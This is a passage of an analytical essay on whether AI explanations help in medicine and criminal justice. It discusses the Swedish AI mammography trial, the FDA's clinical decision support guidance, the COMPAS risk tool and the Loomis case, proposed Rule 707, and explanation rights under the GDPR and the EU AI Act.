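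Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, so doctors will meet wrong advice less often, but they may not become better at recognising it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should. But individual clinicians often could not tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one.

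### The case for testing instead of explaining

If explanations seldom reveal mistakes, hospitals might do better to focus on preventing mistakes. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine.

1. People expect experts to explain why their advice works. Structural engineers can do this because they understand loads and materials well.
2. Doctors often lack such knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear how lithium stabilises mood.
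3. Plausible theories have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong.
4. Doctors' own judgement is partly opaque. They adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that they can't fully describe.
5. The best reason to trust a treatment or a diagnostic system is therefore that careful tests show that it works. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people can read it, more patients will have missed diagnoses or needless tests.

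London concludes that regulators should not require every medical AI system to be explainable. They should limit each system to the tasks for which tests have confirmed its accuracy, ask for trials comparing it with standard care, and keep auditing it afterwards.

A famous apparent counterexample to London's argument is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. This matched the records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care. The mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care, a task for which nobody had tested it.

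The reply is correct, but somebody has to notice the mistake before the hospital sends asthmatic patients home. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because the prediction was accurate on those records. A trial would have revealed it, but at some risk to the patients taking part. Reading the model before a trial is a precaution that takes little effort, although the developer needs to do it.

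Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 paper that calls explainability a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. Advocates expect explanations to build trust, make the model's workings transparent and reveal bias. Ghassemi and colleagues raise three objections. First, current methods show which part of an image mattered but not why, so the clinician has to guess. Second, the explanation may itself be wrong, and a clinician at the bedside cannot test it, so she has a second doubtful output to judge. Third, an explanation can increase her confidence without making the model any better. They accept that developers and auditors can learn from explanations when they study many cases. For the individual patient, they recommend "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*), meaning tests at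 the hospitals that supplied the data and at others.

HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who say that after-the-fact explanations provide only "ersatz understanding". Jabbour's results fit the first of Ghassemi's objections well. The third is less certain, since explanations sometimes lower trust in poor systems. These arguments concern after-the-fact explanations, so they don't apply to a short scoring rule that a doctor can work through by hand.

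### Other hospitals and unusual patients

Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff keep records, so success in one trial doesn't show that it will work elsewhere. Explanations may not solve this problem. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined an AI system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The study compared how reliable the explanations were for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostates of different sizes. The explanations were more reliable for one group at the first hospital, equally reliable for both at the second, and more reliable for the other group at the third. Explanations, like predictions, can therefore become less reliable in a new hospital, and both need to be tested there.

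Another objection is that a model's average accuracy does not settle an individual case. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of serious bleeding, and his doctor knows that he had a bleed ten years ago, which triples the odds. A 20% risk means one chance of bleeding for every four of not bleeding. If the model did not use the old bleed, his odds rise to three for every four, which is a risk of 3 in 7, or about 43%. If the model did use it, his risk is still 20%, and the doctor would be counting the bleed twice. She cannot tell from an accuracy figure which risk is right, because she needs to know which facts the model used. A plain list of inputs would be enough, whereas a feature attribution would add numbers that she might misread.

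A model's accurate recommendations benefit patients only if doctors act on them. A doctor who receives an unexplained recommendation that contradicts her view may ignore it, even if the model is usually better than she is. An explanation might persuade her to follow it, but could also lead her to rely on the model too much.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A large Swedish trial is close to what London asked for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared breast screening with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

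The software was mainly used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram, but it also helped them find cancers. Radiologists saw a risk score from 1 to 10 for each examination and, if the score was high, marks on suspicious spots. The software did not explain why a spot looked suspicious, but a mark shows an expert where to look, like the heatmaps that helped the factory experts.

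Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

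The trial supports London's main claim that a health service can have good grounds for adopting a system whose workings nobody can follow. It provides much stronger evidence for doing so than any heatmap could. The trial does not show that explanations are useless, because no group of radiologists saw the scores without the marks. It also did not test the AI alone.

It also shows how far the objections apply. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group, with about 82 interval cancers, and raised roughly 790 false alarms. A woman whom the radiologists called back therefore had about a 30% chance of having cancer. In general, if $p$ is the share of women with cancer, $s$ the share of cancers that screening finds and $c$ the share of healthy women it clears, the chance is

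$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)} .$$

In the AI group, $p$ was about 0.8%. In a population where 0.25% of women had cancer, about 12% of the women the same system called back would have cancer, even if $s$ and $c$ stayed the same. A hospital elsewhere would have to measure its own rates, as the first objection suggests.

The second objection matters less here, because the 30% is only a reason for further tests, and a biopsy can show whether the woman has cancer. But a patient whom screening wrongly clears gets no biopsy, so radiologists would need some other sign to doubt a low score.

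In this trial, AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers than standard screening, but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, and a few might never have caused illness. Whether finding these cancers is good depends on how one weighs an early cure against unnecessary treatment, and neither a better explanation nor a higher detection rate can decide that.

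### What patients need in order to choose

The same kind of judgement arises for individual patients. Suppose a man with prostate cancer can have surgery or regular monitoring, and a model makes these forecasts.

| | Dies within five years | Lasting incontinence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 10% | 30% |
| Monitoring | 13% | 5% |

Surgery lowers the patient's risk of death by 3 percentage points and raises his risk of incontinence by 25. It is the better choice if he considers death more than about eight times as bad as incontinence (25 divided by 3). Otherwise, monitoring is better. If the software only recommends surgery, its recommendation depends on a judgement about how much worse death is than incontinence, which the patient did not make. An accurate account of how the software forecast each risk would not reveal that judgement.

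Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors would be obliged to align their verdicts with the AI's. If they could not understand how it reached those verdicts, they could not give patients the reasons that an informed choice requires. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability do not accommodate patients' interests.

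The example suggests a partial answer to Bjerring and Busch. The man can make an informed choice from the table if the forecasts are reliable for patients like him, just as patients choose drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. He needs to know the risks of each option, how uncertain they are, and what the recommendation assumes about his priorities. But he may also ask why his risk of death is higher than his brother's. If the reason given is his smoking, he could lower his risk by quitting, but only if smoking causes the risk rather than merely being associated with it in the data. A doctor would have to answer that from medical research, because an explanation of the model cannot distinguish causation from association.

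Explanations can still prompt patients to think. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* examines how ordinary people understand radiology reports. Some participants whose first judgement was wrong corrected it after seeing an explanation for a wrong AI prediction.

### The FDA's fourth criterion

American law gives explanations for clinicians a specific role. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and may require clearance or approval before a company sells one. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

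The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. The second requires the software to work with medical information of the kind doctors discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. The third requires the software to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The fourth requires that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

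The Swedish screening software and Jabbour's models would fail the first criterion even if their explanations were good. The fourth criterion matters for software that works from a patient's record. The FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and what is known or missing about the patient.

| Information | Treatment options for kidney failure (passes) | Follow-up options after a mammogram report (fails) |
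| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose, users and patients | stated | stated |
| Inputs | identified, with requirements for data quality | not adequately disclosed |
| Development and testing | described in plain language, with the clinical guidelines it applies | 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but no details of breast density, ethnicity or whether the test data were independent |
| This patient | how her facts match the guidelines, and which data are missing | nothing on the key variables behind the recommendation |

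Only the last row requires an explanation of a particular output. Most of the rows concern inputs and evidence of accuracy, which would also satisfy much of what London wants. A list of inputs would keep the doctor in the bleeding example from counting the same fact twice.

The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also warns that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can avoid regulation as a device, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours cannot, and neither can a sepsis alarm. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*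 (2026) points out that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time-critical". A company whose software predicts a crisis within a week cannot be sure whether the software will be regulated as a device.

Software that fails a criterion can still reach hospitals, but the FDA oversees it as a device. The exemption therefore depends on clinicians catching mistakes that the FDA might otherwise have looked for. Jabbour's experiment is only indirect evidence against relying on clinicians in this way, because it tested heatmaps on images, which the exemption does not cover. Chanda's experiment is more relevant because CORA answered written questions and linked to its sources. Physicians gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

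The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how many of them clinicians reject.

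## Justice: explanations that must withstand an opponent

Clinicians and patients usually want the same result, but the prosecution and the defence in a criminal case want opposite ones, and each side will search an explanation for something to use against the other. The state has an advantage because it runs the software, keeps the records and chooses what to bring to court. The judge has to reach her own decision and give reasons that a higher court can review.

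Courts also rarely learn whether they were right. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on file. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 commit a crime before trial. She jails the other 40 because of things she heard in court, such as threats. Anyone who checks a risk score against the released defendants will conclude that people with this file have a 20% risk. If half of the 40 would have committed a crime, the true figure is 32%, but if the threats were empty, it may well be 20%. The court's records don't show which figure is correct, and a man in jail cannot prove that he would have committed no crime if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the "selective label" problem.

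### COMPAS and two ways to count mistakes

COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin used as an example of a trade secret, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who tried to reconstruct the calculation found something close to a weighted sum. A rival tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), scores nine factors with whole-number weights. A review of six pretrial tools, including these two, found that they gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

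*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), written for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. In the table, "flagged" means COMPAS rated the person medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
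| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, considered the tool unbiased because a flag was about equally likely to be right for both groups, as the last row shows. ProPublica replied that the results looked very different to defendants whom the tool had wrongly classified. Both sides had a point. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often such scores are right, which is Northpointe's measure, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the first row, which shows how likely the tool was to flag him anyway.

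The rows constrain one another. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flagged people who reoffend, and $m$ the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The share of non-reoffenders who get flagged is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

ProPublica's figures imply that about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended. Even if $v$ were 61% and $m$ were 38% in both groups, the tool would flag 41% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 25% of the White ones. A company can equalise some of these rates, but an imperfect tool cannot equalise all of them while $p$ differs between the groups. The dispute over which rate matters most is about the standard. Revealing it took records of thousands of defendants, and no explanation of a single score would have done so.

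Those records also had faults. A later re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that the journalists' dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the first two rows of the table, but by the formula above, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended falls from 61% to about 52%. A flag still carries some information, because that share is higher than the 36% of all defendants who reoffended. This overall rate is a better baseline than the coin flip to which Northpointe compared 60% accuracy.

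Official records also miss unreported crimes, and they depend on where the police look, much as the benefits office's fraud records depend on whom its inspectors visit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more trust in studies of missed court dates, which a court can count itself.

### What Eric Loomis could check

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three scales, and a warning that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecution still used the scores to argue for a tougher sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history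 and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and imposed sentences totalling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that a secret score had denied him due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The opinion shows what he could examine.

| Open to Loomis | Closed to Loomis |
| --- | --- |
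| 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12) | How much each answer counted |
| The three scores | How the company turned answers into scores |
| Other facts about himself that might make the scores look wrong | Which population the tool compared him with |
| The company's general guide, which said that scores rest largely on criminal history | How the tool used his sex |

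The court found the information in the left-hand column sufficient, noting that the sentencing judge had seen no more than Loomis had. His lawyers had asked for the information in the right-hand column. They argued that Loomis was the person best placed to refute the score but could not do so from a bar chart. Their expert witness added that the court didn't know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

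The lawyers' argument was stronger, at least about mistakes in the record. Proof of wrong data is among the strongest grounds for contesting a decision, but the person has to show that the right data would have led to a different result. Suppose Loomis's record listed twelve arrests when the police had arrested him only ten times. He could have corrected the number, but without the weights or a chance to rerun the calculation, he couldn't have said whether his score would drop by three points or stay the same.

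The secrecy also made it hard to settle Loomis's objection that COMPAS took his sex into account. He thought that being male counted towards the risk itself, while the state maintained that the tool scored everyone alike and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing.

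The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the method secret;
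- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population;
- the developers built it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about groups is serious. The state's own corrections department says that an offender who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. But a judge can do little with the warnings. If a Black defendant has a score of 8, the judge knows that some studies have raised questions, but not whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4.

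The demand for independent reasons is harder to assess. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight", but nobody can check whether that is true. There was little reason to show the judge the score if it made no difference, and if it did, Loomis needed to be able to test it. His lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who is swayed by a score without mentioning it may therefore leave the defence with no grounds for appeal.

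### Judges with and without a score

Because researchers can't observe a judge's reasoning directly, they can test a score's influence by randomising whether she sees it. In the first field trial of this kind, in Wisconsin, judges saw the PSA's recommendation in some bail cases but not in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the result for 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their rates of both kinds of error did not differ significantly from those in cases without it. The 70% figure doesn't measure the recommendation's influence, because judges may have made the same decisions without it.

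*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed the preliminary data, also found little overall effect. It suggested that the PSA might make judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but the later analyses found no significant effect on error rates for either sex. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that when judges and the PSA disagreed, the PSA tended to be harsher. Whether it was too harsh depends on how we weigh a missed court date or a new crime against needless cash bail, which is again a question of where to set the threshold.

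The PSA is about as readable as a risk score gets, so its small effect is discouraging for anyone who expects readability alone to improve decisions. But the trial only varied whether judges saw the score. The experiments in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review likewise vary the advice, not the explanation that comes with it, so we know little about how explanations affect real judges. A second trial, in Utah, has the advantage that the researchers could see all the information the judges had. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this trial to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone.

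Simulations have suggested far larger benefits than the Wisconsin trial delivered. In a 2018 study summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. To deal with the missing outcomes, they relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. The judges in their data released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge. But the estimated benefits depend on judges following the algorithm, and they often don't.

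Judges are sometimes right to override an algorithm. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether they will misbehave. A useful explanation for a judge might therefore only need to list what the score already covers and show which of the remaining facts predict anything, which can be established only from outcome data.

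Overreliance, the main danger in the medical experiments, seems less of a problem here. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges in Virginia had a score to help them at sentencing, but its influence declined over the years. They were also harsher towards Black defendants than the tool recommended, which suggests that the freedom to override can let in bias as well as good judgement. This evidence is almost entirely American and covers a handful of tools.

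### Evidence from a program that nobody can question

Software can also help to prove who committed the crime. Face recognition compares a picture from the scene with a database and returns possible matches. Programs for DNA mixtures, which are samples that contain several people's DNA, calculate a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the sample is if the defendant contributed to it than if a stranger did.

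A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how dark it was and whether she first described somebody taller. An explanation of a single software output does not allow this kind of questioning. Suppose the police search a million photographs, and the software highlights the defendant's eyes and jaw as the basis for the match. The highlights may accurately show what the software relied on, but if it wrongly matches one unrelated face in 100,000, the search will also return about ten people who have nothing to do with the crime, and the highlights on their faces may look just as convincing. The defence needs the software's error rate for pictures as dark and blurred as the one the police used, and the names of the other candidates.

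With DNA, there is a neat way to test the number itself. If the program's ratios are correct, then for any value $x$,

$$\Pr(\text{ratio} \ge x \mid \text{not a contributor}) \le \frac{1}{x}.$$

This holds because the average ratio among people who did not contribute can be at most 1. If more than one in a thousand of them got a ratio of 1,000 or more, the average would be above 1. Suppose the program gives the defendant a ratio of 100,000. An expert with access to the program could run the same sample against a million randomly generated DNA profiles. At most about ten should reach 100,000. If 200 do, the program exaggerates the evidence on this sample, and no explanation of the defendant's own ratio would have revealed it.

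A developer's published tests are no substitute for this kind of access if they used mixtures from two people and the sample contains four. Reading the source code may reveal a mistake that affects only rare samples, which even a large test could miss, but it doesn't show how often the software is wrong.

### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they used. But a party can try to avoid this requirement by presenting AI output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a face recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026),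 the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the expert standard to the output itself. The first version was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the committee found the comments mixed but helpful. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad, and some saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Others worried that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows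 this".

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules then wrote a revised draft, which covers only artificial intelligence. It requires reasonable notice to the other side and, in all but exceptional cases, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A draft note tells judges what to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
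- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it;
- whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works.

Most of this list concerns tests and access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, but the party offering it can overcome this with an expert and validation studies that show a low error rate. The draft therefore lets tests make up for a missing explanation, which is London's position on medical AI. The committee still worries that jurors cannot watch a program being cross-examined, and suggests that judges tell them not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

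None of this is in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee decided in May 2026 not to release the revised draft for comment until technical experts had reviewed it, and in June its parent body sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start date more than three years away. Even that may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

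Bellin would rather extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, so that it also covers what an AI told them. The committee thinks the present rule probably doesn't apply to AI statements, because its remedy is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination and a program cannot be cross-examined. But the lack of cross-examination is also an argument for excluding such statements, and Bellin's proposal would start by excluding them.

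The familiar exceptions to the hearsay rule are harder to apply to programs. Many depend on why a person in a certain situation is likely to tell the truth, and a program has no such motives, so judges would probably ask for test results under this approach too.

Neither reform would have helped Loomis. He argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin declined to consider the point because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

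A related draft, Rule 901(c), deals with recordings that one side calls fake. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the person who objects must produce evidence of fabrication before the other side has to show that the recording is probably authentic. The suggested evidence includes odd timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. A defendant can seldom find these if the police have the file. The committee had not approved this draft either when it met in October 2026. So far the problem looks rare. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had seen a litigant challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake.

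### Reasons that a higher court can review

People who defend opaque scores often reply that judges are opaque too, and there is good evidence that they are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they set bail by weighing many factors, but seemed to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. In a later experiment, a rule with two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. American judges in trademark cases work through lists of up to thirteen factors, only two of which appear to matter.

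Appeals do little to correct this, because a higher court reviews the reasons a judge gave, not the causes of the decision. In Wisconsin, it can overturn a sentence if the judge explained no reasoning, relied on facts not in the record, misapplied the law or considered something improper. The last ground requires clear and convincing proof. The Loomis opinion describes an earlier defendant, Harris, who said a judge had punished him for staying at home while his child's mother worked. The higher court let the sentence stand because it found that the judge's remarks were reasonably connected to proper factors, such as Harris's character. The judge may still have held it against Harris that he was a man without a job, since the appeal could establish only that acceptable reasons were available.

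The reply is therefore right about causes, but it overlooks that an opponent can refute written reasons. If a judge writes that a defendant has missed three court dates, the defence can show that he was in hospital for two of them. A score of 8 contains no such statement to refute.

Language models complicate the comparison because they can write reasons for any result. Judges have begun to use these models. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, describes a panel of three judges at a conference run by a legal software company. The account favours practical safeguards in a judge's office over blanket bans, and treats human judgement and final accountability as non-negotiable. This is limited evidence, because the company sells AI tools to lawyers and three judges may not represent the views of judges in general.

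Suppose a judge decides to refuse bail and asks a model to draft the ruling. The draft cites the defendant's missed court dates, the seriousness of the charge and two precedents. A higher court can check all of this as it would the judge's own writing, and the defence will soon notice if one of the precedents doesn't exist. But the draft can't record what persuaded the judge, because she had decided before the model wrote it. If she reads it and sincerely adopts its reasons, they can still justify the ruling.

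A judge who writes her own ruling may also find her reasons after deciding, but she sometimes discovers that she can't make the argument work, and changes her mind. A model that drafts the ruling for her will rarely flag that difficulty. A judge who uses a model could regain some of this benefit by noting her main reasons before she sees a draft, or by asking for a second ruling that grants bail on the same file. If the second draft is as convincing as the first, the first draft's fluency is not evidence that she decided correctly.

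The order matters more if the model drafts first and the judge then signs, because the model's recommendation may have shaped the decision. The defence then has reason to ask what shaped the recommendation. If the defendant suspects that his race did, he cannot settle the matter from the text, just as Harris could not from the judge's remarks. But a model, unlike a judge, can be run again many times on the same file with only the defendant's race changed, provided the court has kept the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model, and lets the defence use them.

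## Requirements proposed for responsible explanations, and how they fare against the evidence

The organisation's obligations determine whether a defendant can insist on rerunning a model, or a benefits claimant on seeing her file. Two general European Union laws deal with these obligations.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. When it relies on a law, that law must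 provide suitable safeguards. Article 15 also gives people the right to see their data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's introductory text, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her even suggested her credit was very good.

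A court in Vienna had to work out what else CK could demand. The court's expert listed items including her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could have used these scores to test what the agency told her. If the agency applies one fixed rule to everybody, two people with identical data must get identical scores, so a single mismatched pair would disprove its account.

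The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible and show which data the agency used, even if the model is complex. Giving her only a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

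This suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and the technical evidence mostly supports it. The agency can rerun the model with different data to find out exactly how the result would have changed. A feature attribution would be a poor substitute, since it may not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. But the agency can still choose which of the many true counterfactuals to report.

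The benefits office could probably meet the Court's standard in three sentences: "We used two facts from your file, your late reports and your changes of address. We investigate everyone who has both. If either had been missing, we would not have selected you." The claimant would learn more from this than from the formula, but would not learn how often the office is wrong or why it treats these facts as suspicious.

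The ruling is weaker on verification. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let people check its accuracy, and the Court's answer does not require this. CK can check her own data under another part of Article 15, but she may need the data protection authority to find out whether the agency described its method truthfully. The authority can demand access to everything it needs.

If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to an authority or court, which decides how much CK may see. An Austrian rule generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. A review procedure like the GDPR's in Wisconsin would have let Eric Loomis ask a judge to examine the weights in COMPAS. In Europe, however, the GDPR would not have helped him, because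 it does not cover the use of data in criminal prosecutions, which falls under a separate EU directive.

### When a human is involved

The GDPR right applies only to decisions that are solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice read this condition broadly. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The right can therefore apply to a credit agency's score even when another company, such as a phone company, makes the final decision.

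It is less clear what happens when an official reviews each case. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion by Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) for Austria's social affairs ministry, reports a widespread view that Article 22 did not apply if human involvement ensured individual review. This view largely ignored automation bias, which is a serious omission, since a biased model misled the clinicians in Sarah Jabbour's study even though they assessed every patient individually. A caseworker could likewise examine a claimant's file and still follow the score, and the claimant might lose the right to an explanation because the caseworker was involved.

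The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in mid-August that the European Parliament was still considering them and that further negotiations were likely. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes them as not yet law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

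### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products and reserves its strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to give deployers enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly, including its accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand those limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. Neither article directly gives anything to the person the deployer is making a decision about.

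Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

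Article 86 can apply even when a human made the decision, so it can cover cases that the GDPR does not. Wendehorst and Dorffner, citing Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), argue in *Enlightenment 4.0* that it covers any use of AI that is likely by its nature to influence the result substantially. A recital in the Act refers more narrowly to decisions that rest predominantly on the AI's output. Wendehorst is not neutral, since the article can be traced at least indirectly to proposals in one of her earlier opinions. But there is a good argument for the broader reading, since Article 86 would otherwise add little to the GDPR.

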